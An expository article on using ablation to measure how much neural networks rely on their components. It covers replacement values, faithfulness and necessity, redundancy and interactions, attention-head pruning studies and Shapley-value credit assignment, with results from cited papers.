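# Using ablation to measure how much a neural network relies on its subcircuits

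## How removing a part becomes a measure of importance

Ablation means running a trained neural network with part of it removed and recording how much worse it performs. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units and the weighted connections between them. Training adjusts the weights until the whole network performs well, but no engineer decides which unit will do which job, so researchers use ablation to find out afterwards. Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

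The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers since Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century have inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts the best-known modern case, patient H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgery that removed mainly his hippocampus. Brenda Milner and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky applied the same reasoning to artificial networks in *Skeletonization*, comparing how well a network performs with and without a given unit.

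Engineers also use the phrase "ablation study" when they leave out a newly invented module to show that it is worth including, which *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out they often do. Interpretability researchers instead remove parts of a finished network to learn how it works.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of damage in language models, calls degraded performance under ablation "a reasonable definition of importance". Whether it is reasonable depends on when a researcher can interpret the score as how much the network relies on a part, or "values" it, which can simply mean how much the part contributes to the network's performance. That interpretation can be wrong even when every measurement is correct. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor,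 disabled its transistors one at a time and noted which video games would no longer start. Some transistors were indispensable to particular games, but Jonas and Kording called the result "grossly misleading" because a transistor carries out a simple operation that has nothing to do with any one game.

### The network as a graph of parts

Removing part of a network requires first defining its parts. Researchers describe a network as a computational graph, in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from one component to another when the second takes the first one's output as input. A component may be a single neuron, a whole layer or something in between. In an image classifier it is often a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. A subcircuit is any set of components and edges within the graph, and a circuit is a subcircuit that,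 according to the people who identified it, performs a particular task.

Almost all language models are transformers, which have a layout that makes them unusually convenient to take apart. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a series of blocks, which consist of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, while an MLP layer works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

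What matters for ablation is how these components communicate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a shared channel, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its result. At any depth the stream is simply a sum:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP blocks

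Heads in the same layer work in parallel and independently, so each adds its own term to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore remove one term without removing the others. But every later component reads from the altered stream and may change its own output in response, so the experimenter measures the combined effect of the missing term and all of those changes.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes ablating a node, which changes what every later component receives, from the finer intervention of ablating an edge, which changes what only one of them receives. One can also isolate a complete path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this is often impractical in a large model.

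### The score and its units

The basic quantity is a subtraction. For a model M and a part A, the ablation effect is

Δ(A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P is a measure of performance on a chosen task. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, take P to be a loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse, so a positive Δ means damage. With accuracy the sign turns round, and most authors then simply report the drop.

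Mozer and Smolensky had already written the same formula, the error without the unit minus the error with it, and they gave a reason for preferring it to inspecting the connection weights. They trained a small network on a task in which only the first of four inputs mattered. The third input was weakly correlated with the answer, and it seemed somewhat important judging by its connection strength, which was 0.83 compared with 3.15 for the first. But its ablation effect was only 0.06, compared with 5.36 for the first.

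Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five attention heads ranked highest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 40.6% on that test and about 1% on general tasks. Removing five random heads lowered its GSM8K accuracy by about 6%. The random removal is a matched control, a disturbance of the same size applied to parts that weren't singled out. Without it, the 40.6% drop would be hard to interpret. The gap between targeted and random removal can be much smaller. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), replacing the 1% of units selected for a grammatical phenomenon with a mean value lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88%, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

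Accuracy changes only when removing a component flips an answer, a weakness that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Usually many components contribute to an answer. Removing one may weaken the answer considerably without flipping it, so that component scores zero, while removing another happens to cross the threshold, so that component is credited with the whole effect. Most work on circuits therefore uses a continuous measure.

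Loss is one, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. "Right" can refer to the true answer or to whatever the intact model would have said. The two come apart on questions that the intact model gets wrong, where an ablation that happens to correct the mistake lowers the first loss and raises the second. Li and Janson use the model's own predictions. A common way to compare whole predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

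D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

with p the intact model's probabilities over possible next tokens y, and q the ablated model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows with any departure, improvements included. That makes it hard to fool. It also picks up a good deal of change that has nothing to do with the task.

The logit difference is a narrower measure. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a specific wrong answer such as "Rome". A component that only makes the model more inclined to name a city raises both logits and leaves the difference unchanged. The measure also suits the additive residual stream, because a component that adds a fixed amount to the stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or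 by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but warn that if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, any crude damage that pushes all answers towards equality will look like an improvement.

The choice of error measure can even reverse a ranking. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a general rule, covering fifteen of sixteen cases, and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, they scored 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked higher. This happened partly because Mozer and Smolensky estimated each score from the slope of the error instead of removing the unit, and the slope of a squared error approaches zero as the error does. Similar shortcuts are still common in large models, where removing every component in turn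 takes too long.

### What goes in the removed part's place

"Removing" is a slightly misleading word. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the later layers must receive something. The usual replacement values are these:

- Zero: the part's whole output disappears, including whatever is the same on every input.
- The mean of the part's outputs over a set of inputs: what varies across the set disappears, and what is constant across it survives.
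- A value resampled from another input: information about the present input disappears, while constant information survives and the other input's details come along with it.
- The value from a counterfactual input, a near-copy of the present one with the decisive detail changed: only the information about that detail disappears, and everything the two inputs share survives.
- Noise, added to the part's output or to the embeddings of key words: the signal blurs, and how much of it survives depends on the strength of the noise.

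Li and Janson add a sixth option, a constant fitted to reduce the network's performance as little as possible. They also point out that counterfactual values and noise can carry information about the current input, while zero, the mean and a resampled value cannot, because they don't depend on it.

The choice between zeros and means matters more in some models than in others. It made little difference for the five mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B, where the loss on GSM8K was 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. In the study of grammatical units, the drops produced by the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The two methods are nearly the same in those five models because the average activation is close to zero, which is often not the case in GPT-2.

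In other cases the choice of replacement value determines what belongs to the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes, at each position, the share of preceding characters that are x's. The only useful information one of its connections carries is the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore appears dispensable under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three search algorithms based on resampling failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit, and had all three algorithms search over connections, each recovered it perfectly.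 They conclude that a task is not fully specified until the replacement value is, and that researchers should use zeros to study how a model comes to output a name at all and means to study how it selects the right one.

A replacement value can also put the network into an off-distribution state, a pattern of internal activity that it never produces on ordinary inputs. Later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Researchers disagree about which values are safe. Miller and colleagues count the mean among the better choices because it stays closer to normal activity than zero does. According to the 2023 circuit-discovery paper, Chan and colleagues object that both means and zeros stray too far from activations that could actually occur. The average of many outputs may well be a value the component never produces.

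Noise is probably the riskiest choice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted factual prompts in GPT-2 XL by either adding noise to the name of a landmark or other subject or swapping it for a similar one. They then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time to see where the right answer came back. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, at two to five times the height of the peak with swapped names, which barely stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms and recommend swapping names instead, though they do not dismiss the noise results as an illusion.

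### Removing a part and removing everything else

The experiments so far remove the part under study. The opposite experiment keeps that part and ablates the rest of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice both are matters of degree. Researchers measure necessity by how much performance falls when they remove the subcircuit, and sufficiency by how closely the subcircuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called faithfulness.

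*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness against a floor, the performance m(∅) that remains when every component is ablated. In symbols,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m(C) is the performance of the subcircuit C on its own and m(M) that of the intact model. A perfect circuit scores 1. Putting the network without C in the place of C gives a companion score for necessity, known as completeness, and here the ideal is 0: with the circuit gone, nothing should be left of the task.

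Keep-only experiments replace far more of the network than ordinary ablations do, so the choice of replacement value affects the result more. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the selected components alone preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The paper considers the 33% figure the least informative, because much of what a model writes to the residual stream works against the token it finally predicts, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this opposition too.

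Some authors use "sufficient" for a weaker test, in which they run the model on a spoiled prompt and restore one component's original output to see whether the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented example to show that a component can pass this test even when the model also needs another component. Suppose a model needs two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": an early head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back even though the head's output is still spoiled, because the neuron's stored output already includes the head's effect.

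Passing a sufficiency test also doesn't make a part necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises papers that change a behaviour by intervening on a set of components and then call that set *the* mechanism, since other pathways may work just as well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets the most demanding standard, which is that ablating any combination of the supposedly unimportant components on a given input, not just all of them together, should leave the output unchanged.

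### Why the scores of two parts need not add up

The difference between the two experiments is clearest in a network with just two parts, A and B. Let the loss be 0 when the network solves its task and 1 when it fails, and suppose it fails if both parts are missing. Either part might be enough alone, both might be needed, or each might contribute half.

| | Either suffices | Both needed | Each adds half |
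|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness of A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If either of two parts is enough to perform a task, removing one at a time has no effect, even though the network relies entirely on the pair. When the task requires both, removing either one eliminates all of the performance, so their scores add up to twice the performance there was to lose, or ten times with ten such parts.

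The reason is that each single score compares the intact network with a network that still has all its other parts. Write L for the loss, with the missing parts in brackets. The sum of the single effects exceeds the joint effect by

L(A) + L(B) − L(A, B) − L(none)

which is −1 in the first column and +1 in the second. It is zero only where the damage from one removal is the same whether or not the other part is present. Nothing in the way networks learn guarantees that, and so there is no total to which single scores must sum.

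Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates and examine how each affects the search for circuits. Methods that remove connections and look for damage find AND and ADDER gates completely but miss some or all of an OR gate. Methods that restore connections find OR and ADDER gates completely but miss some or all of an AND gate. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate, so removing a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour very well can still leave the model largely unharmed. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically join several backup paths for the same function. A backup component matters little until another component is removed. It then compensates for the loss, an effect known as self-repair, which makes the removed component look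 less important than it was.

Real networks also produce a fourth arrangement, in which a second removal undoes the harm of the first. In neuroscience, this happens in the Sprague effect, where one brain lesion disrupts a behaviour and another partly or fully restores it. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a handful of such pairs in a small network they had evolved to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. In the same network, removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections barely changed the score, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When they removed parts in many combinations and averaged the results with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential neuron.

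## Single channels and attention heads

A neural network can reach almost perfect accuracy on its training data by learning patterns that also hold for new data, or by memorising individual examples. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to compare the two cases. A "single direction" is the activity of one unit or a weighted combination of several. They expected a memorising network to use more of its capacity, so that removing a direction at random would be more likely to remove something the network needs.

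They tested this on three image classifiers: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object). To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then set more and more units to zero, in random order. A unit was a neuron in the MNIST network and a whole channel in the other two, where they removed channels only from the last three layers. As they removed units, they plotted accuracy on the training images, because nothing about a shuffled label carries over to new images.

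All the curves started near 100% and fell to chance, but they fell considerably sooner in networks that had learned shuffled labels. More shuffling did not always make the curves fall faster.

Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust to removals than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on unseen images. The curve might help engineers choose between networks when they cannot set aside data for testing.

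Training with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step, can also make a network robust to removal. When MNIST networks were trained this way on shuffled labels, their accuracy fell little until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropout had switched off, and then it fell quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network can store just enough copies of what it has memorised to withstand dropout during training.

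### Selective units and important units

Some units respond strongly to one class of image and hardly at all to others. A unit that is active only for cats looks like a cat detector, and it would be natural to assume that the network needs it. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean activity across all other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit equally active for every class, to 1, for a unit active for only one.

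A unit's selectivity poorly predicted the damage from removing it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its most selective units "may be misleading", and that such units might even harm performance.

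Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy had hidden the damage. They removed single channels from two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, and recorded the accuracy for each class separately. One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, a drop that would normally seem negligible, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

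Overall accuracy barely changed because, with equally many test images per class, it is the mean of the class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes therefore lowers it by only 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer of the same network, removing a single channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the channels, but always changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

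The worst of 365 results could look bad by chance, but a comparison by Zhou and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They rotated the layer's activity so that each new axis mixed many channels, removed one axis at a time and rotated the rest back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing real channels. They also removed sets of channels chosen for their effect on one class. Removing five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of channels made almost no difference.

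When damage was measured per class, removing a more selective channel tended to hurt the worst-hit class more, even though selectivity still failed to predict the overall loss. Both papers' measurements can therefore be right. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar pattern in another image classifier, VGG-19, where deleting a quarter of a layer's filters could hurt a particular class much more, or much less, than the average class.

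Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found another problem with averaging, this time across layers. They trained dozens of small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and removed neurons in order of how selective they were or how much information they carried about the class. These measures were again poor guides to importance when they ranked all of a network's neurons together. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing high-scoring neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero.

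They explain this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in later layers tend to be more selective, but later layers also contain more redundancy, so each neuron matters less. Pooling the layers therefore makes selective neurons look unimportant. Redundancy was considerable in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where the network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 neurons were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough to preserve full accuracy.

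This probably doesn't fully explain the original finding. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately, and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later layers. Those networks used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activity. Amjad and colleagues got unclear results when they used it.

### Zero or the mean

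Morcos and colleagues chose zero as the replacement value after comparing it with the mean. In their CIFAR-10 networks, setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activity, possibly because ReLU units often output exactly zero. Later layers therefore receive zero often, but may receive the average less often.

Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the result in general. Setting neurons to zero was clearly less harmful than setting them to their mean in ReLU networks trained with dropout, particularly in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, using the mean sometimes did less damage, and the outcome also depended on the order in which they removed the neurons. They point out that replacing a neuron with any constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases, the fixed numbers that neurons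 add to their inputs. Using zero leaves the biases unchanged, while using the mean corrects them for the loss of the neuron's average signal, so any difference between the two ablations' scores comes from this correction.

### Attention heads in translation models and BERT

A year later, two groups asked how many attention heads a transformer needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied a large English-to-French translation model and BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model has an encoder that processes the English sentence and a decoder that generates the French one. It has six layers of 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the encoder, within the decoder and from the decoder to the encoder.

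"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) tested a translation model after setting the output of one attention head at a time to zero, without changing the weights. It measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed individually, and in four of those cases the score improved. The intact model scored 36.05, and the largest drop from removing a single head was 0.53 points.

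Next they removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. Most layers still worked about as well as before. The exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 points. That layer needs several heads, which testing single heads within the encoder could not have shown.

Removing heads one at a time doesn't show how many a model can lose at once. Michel and colleagues therefore removed heads from the whole network in steps of 10%, starting with those that a gradient-based estimate ranked as least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably declined. Further removals reduced performance sharply. Many heads are dispensable only while others remain, perhaps because some serve as backups.

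Heads seem to become dispensable during training. In a smaller German–English model, removing heads after the first or second epoch lowered the score in proportion to the number removed, regardless of which heads they were. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85 to 90% of its score. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such surpluses. In a simple attention model whose data contain F hidden features, roughly one head per feature is enough, so about H − F of H heads can be removed.

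### What retraining changes

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads in a different way. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training a finished translation model with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. The new training objective was

total loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

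where a larger λ closes more gates. The gates settled almost completely open or almost completely closed, so the researchers could simply delete the heads behind the closed ones. Meanwhile, the weights of the encoder kept changing.

This method could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model while lowering its BLEU score by only 0.15. In a model trained on film subtitles, it could remove 44 of 48 while lowering the score by 0.25. The heads removed last tended to have recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, others linked a verb to its subject or object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

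These numbers look much more dramatic than the 20% that Michel and colleagues could remove, but they answer a different question. The ordinary ablation effect, L(W without A) − L(W), compares the losses of two networks with the same weights W. Retraining turns it into

effect after retraining = min over W′ of L(W′ without A) − L(W)

where W′ stands for any weights that further training might find. The fixed-weight effect measures how much this particular network uses part A. The effect after retraining measures how much worse the best network without A would be. If one unit detects beds and retraining teaches another unit to do so, the effect after retraining is zero, even though the original network depended on the bed detector for every bedroom it recognised.

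Voita and colleagues saw this happen as the number of heads shrank. Some functions "drifted" to other heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. When the researchers pruned only the encoder, they froze the decoder's weights so that the encoder's functions could not move there. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that if the remaining heads change too much during retraining, they no longer correspond one to one to the original heads, so measuring their importance may reveal nothing about the originals.

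Removing heads and retraining the remaining network does not show that it could have learned the task without them. Voita and colleagues pruned an English–Russian model from 144 heads to 26, which lowered its score from 29.6 to 28.90. A new network with the same 26 heads, trained from random weights, reached only 28.41. The removed heads evidently helped during training, even though the trained model scored nearly as well without them.

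The two studies differed in how they chose heads as well as in retraining. Michel and colleagues ranked heads and removed them in order, while Voita and colleagues searched for a set of heads that works well together. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) help to separate these factors in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, because they learned which heads to remove while keeping every weight frozen. When they removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, or 61%, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads raised it to 146.82. With a careful choice of heads, it can therefore be possible to remove most of them without retraining the weights. But choosing them took 1,000 steps of optimisation on Wikipedia text, which is itself a form of training, and the improvement may partly reflect the model becoming more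 specialised in Wikipedia.

The same experiment provides a language-model counterpart to the finding that memorising image classifiers are fragile. Given the first 16 tokens, the intact GPT-2 XL could continue 5,590 passages from its training data word for word. With the selected heads removed, it could continue only 315. Random removal reduced the number further, to 140, but the perplexity figures show that it also made the model so bad at predicting text that it could hardly have recited anything. The lower count is therefore not evidence that random removal is a better way to suppress memorised text.

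### Removing heads and layers from recent models

Michel and colleagues' observation that removing some heads improves performance also holds in newer models. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three language models of about 3 billion parameters each for heads whose removal improves a given task. They zeroed each head in turn, tried combinations of up to three of the ten best candidates, and tested the best combination on new questions. Performance improved for all twelve pairs of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

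A head with a negative score on one task is not necessarily a defect, since it may be there because of another task. Similarly, a channel with almost no effect on overall accuracy may be essential for bedrooms. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a small attention model with two tasks, one that needs a certain feature of the input and one that must ignore it. They proved that training can concentrate this feature in particular heads, and that removing such a head helps one task and harms the other, even when training has found the best compromise between them. They do not claim that this happens in SmolLM3.

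Single heads are sometimes more important than they were in the 2019 translation model. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed heads one at a time from the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Most removals made little or no difference, but removing certain single heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by about 60 percentage points. Song and colleagues describe these as reasoning heads. However, heads so close to the output may instead affect how the model writes or finishes its answer, which could also greatly lower the score.

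The answer format affects how important a whole layer seems when it is removed. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the model had to write out its answers to the same questions, the same ablations showed that removing middle and deep layers also substantially reduced performance. A researcher using only the option probabilities would have concluded that most of the network was redundant.

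In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such losses come only from garbled writing. They asked the model for the answer to short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token, so rambling could not affect the result. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still reduced accuracy considerably, so at least part of the damage was to arithmetic itself.

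They then removed about a quarter of the layers from three models and retrained them on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K problems. The retraining updated all the remaining weights and used the same kind of problem as the test, so it gave the models a good opportunity to recover.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, intact | After removal | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
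| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The third model, Mistral-7B, recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before the removal, though its own training solutions contained many more errors. Performance recovered much better on tests that only require choosing among given answers, where the pruned Llama kept about 90% of its original performance after more general retraining.

With fixed weights, Llama depends on the removed layers for nearly all of its performance on GSM8K. Retraining recovers well over half of that performance, so the remaining layers can learn to do much of what the removed layers did. The other 28 points may reflect something a shallower network cannot do, or something it could learn with more training. The formula for the effect after retraining assumes the best possible weights, but an experiment can only use the best weights it finds, so any error from this overestimates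 how much the network needs the removed part. Shrestha and colleagues therefore do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

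## Dividing credit among filters with Shapley values

A component that looks dispensable in a complete network may matter a great deal once others are missing, as with the translation model's attention heads. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore averages each component's contribution over many partly ablated networks. It treats an image classifier as a cooperative game in which the players are the filters, each of which produces one channel, and the payoff is the classifier's accuracy. It divides this payoff among the filters using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

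Imagine starting with every filter ablated and restoring the filters one by one in a random order. Each filter gets credit for the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Removing the filters in the reverse order produces the same changes. For a network of n components, the formula is

φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

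where the sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out i, V(S) is the performance when only the components in S are intact, |S| is the number of components in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In other words, the formula averages the contribution of i over all sets of the same size, and then over the n possible sizes. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each ablated filter's output with its mean over a set of validation images and left all the weights unchanged.

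Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, known as axioms:

- The values of all components add up to the performance of the whole network (strictly, to its performance above whatever remains when every component is ablated).
- A component that never changes the performance, whichever others are present, has a value of zero.
- Two components that make the same difference to every set of other components have equal values.
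- If one performance measure is the sum of two others, a component's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Suppose a performance measure equals 1 if every component in some group is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside the group must get zero, and those inside must share the 1 equally. Any performance measure is a weighted sum of measures like this, so the fourth axiom determines every component's value.

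### Equal shares for substitutes and partners

In the earlier example of a network with two parts, A and B, suppose performance is 1 when the network solves its task and 0 when it fails. If either part is enough, restoring the first part raises performance from 0 to 1 and restoring the other adds nothing. If the task needs both, restoring the first adds nothing and restoring the second adds 1. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is one half in both cases.

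The values now add up to the performance of the whole network, whereas the single ablation effects added up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. But the Shapley values no longer show whether A and B are substitutes or partners. An interaction term recovers the difference. It equals the sum of the two single ablation effects minus the effect of removing both parts:

| | Either suffices | Both needed | Each adds half |
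|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a larger network, the Shapley interaction index averages this term over all sets of other components that might be present. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains that a negative index indicates redundancy and a positive index indicates complementarity.

"Complementarity" can be misleading, though. In the *Space Invaders* network that Fakhar and Hilgetag studied, the strongest positive interaction was between two connections to neuron 0, which makes the player do nothing. One is an input that excites the neuron, and the other is the neuron's connection to itself, which inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes the player freeze, but cutting the input as well prevents this and restores the score. The interaction is positive because the self-connection stops the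 input from doing harm, even though the two do not produce good play together. The input connection had a negative Shapley value, although cutting it alone made hardly any difference.

Measuring interactions takes a lot of computation, since a classifier with 17,216 filters has about 148 million pairs. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, instead search language models for stable groups of neurons whose joint ablation has a different effect from the summed effects of ablating them separately.

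### Estimating the values

Even the Shapley values of single filters are impossible to calculate exactly in a large network. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters, and an exact calculation would require measuring its accuracy with every possible subset of them. Ghorbani and Zou began by sampling random orderings of the filters, removing the filters one by one in each order and recording each change in accuracy.

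They also stopped removing filters in a given order once the accuracy fell below a threshold, and gave the remaining filters no credit for that order. Removing about 10% of the filters at random ruined Inception-v3's accuracy, so stopping early avoided more than 90% of the measurements.

The algorithm further reduces sampling by looking only for the 100 most important filters. After each round, it calculates a confidence interval for every filter's value. It keeps sampling only those filters whose interval contains the hundredth-largest value, because the others are already clearly in or out of the top 100. This method, a type of multi-armed bandit algorithm, needed only 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling in SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to classify faces by gender. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Computing the values for Inception-v3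 still took 21 hours on a cluster of 100 machines.

### Thirty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou then removed the filters with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3 and measured its accuracy on images they had not used to calculate those values.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest values | 8% |
| 30 with the highest values | Chance level |
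| 20 at random | No change |

Thirty filters are less than 0.2% of the total, so the network relies heavily on a small fraction of its filters. But the random removals are a somewhat loose control, because the top 100 filters are more common in early layers, which feed into every later layer, while the random filters come from the whole network. Removing random filters from the same layers as the top filters would show how much of the damage is due to the particular filters and how much to their position.

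Rankings by other methods were less effective. When Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by neuron conductance, a score based on gradients, they had to remove about twice as many to bring accuracy down to chance. They also calculated Shapley values for single classes, after excluding the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value lowered accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. With conductance, the figures were 64% and 40%. The test used only 25 images, so the gap between 20% and 64% is 11 images.

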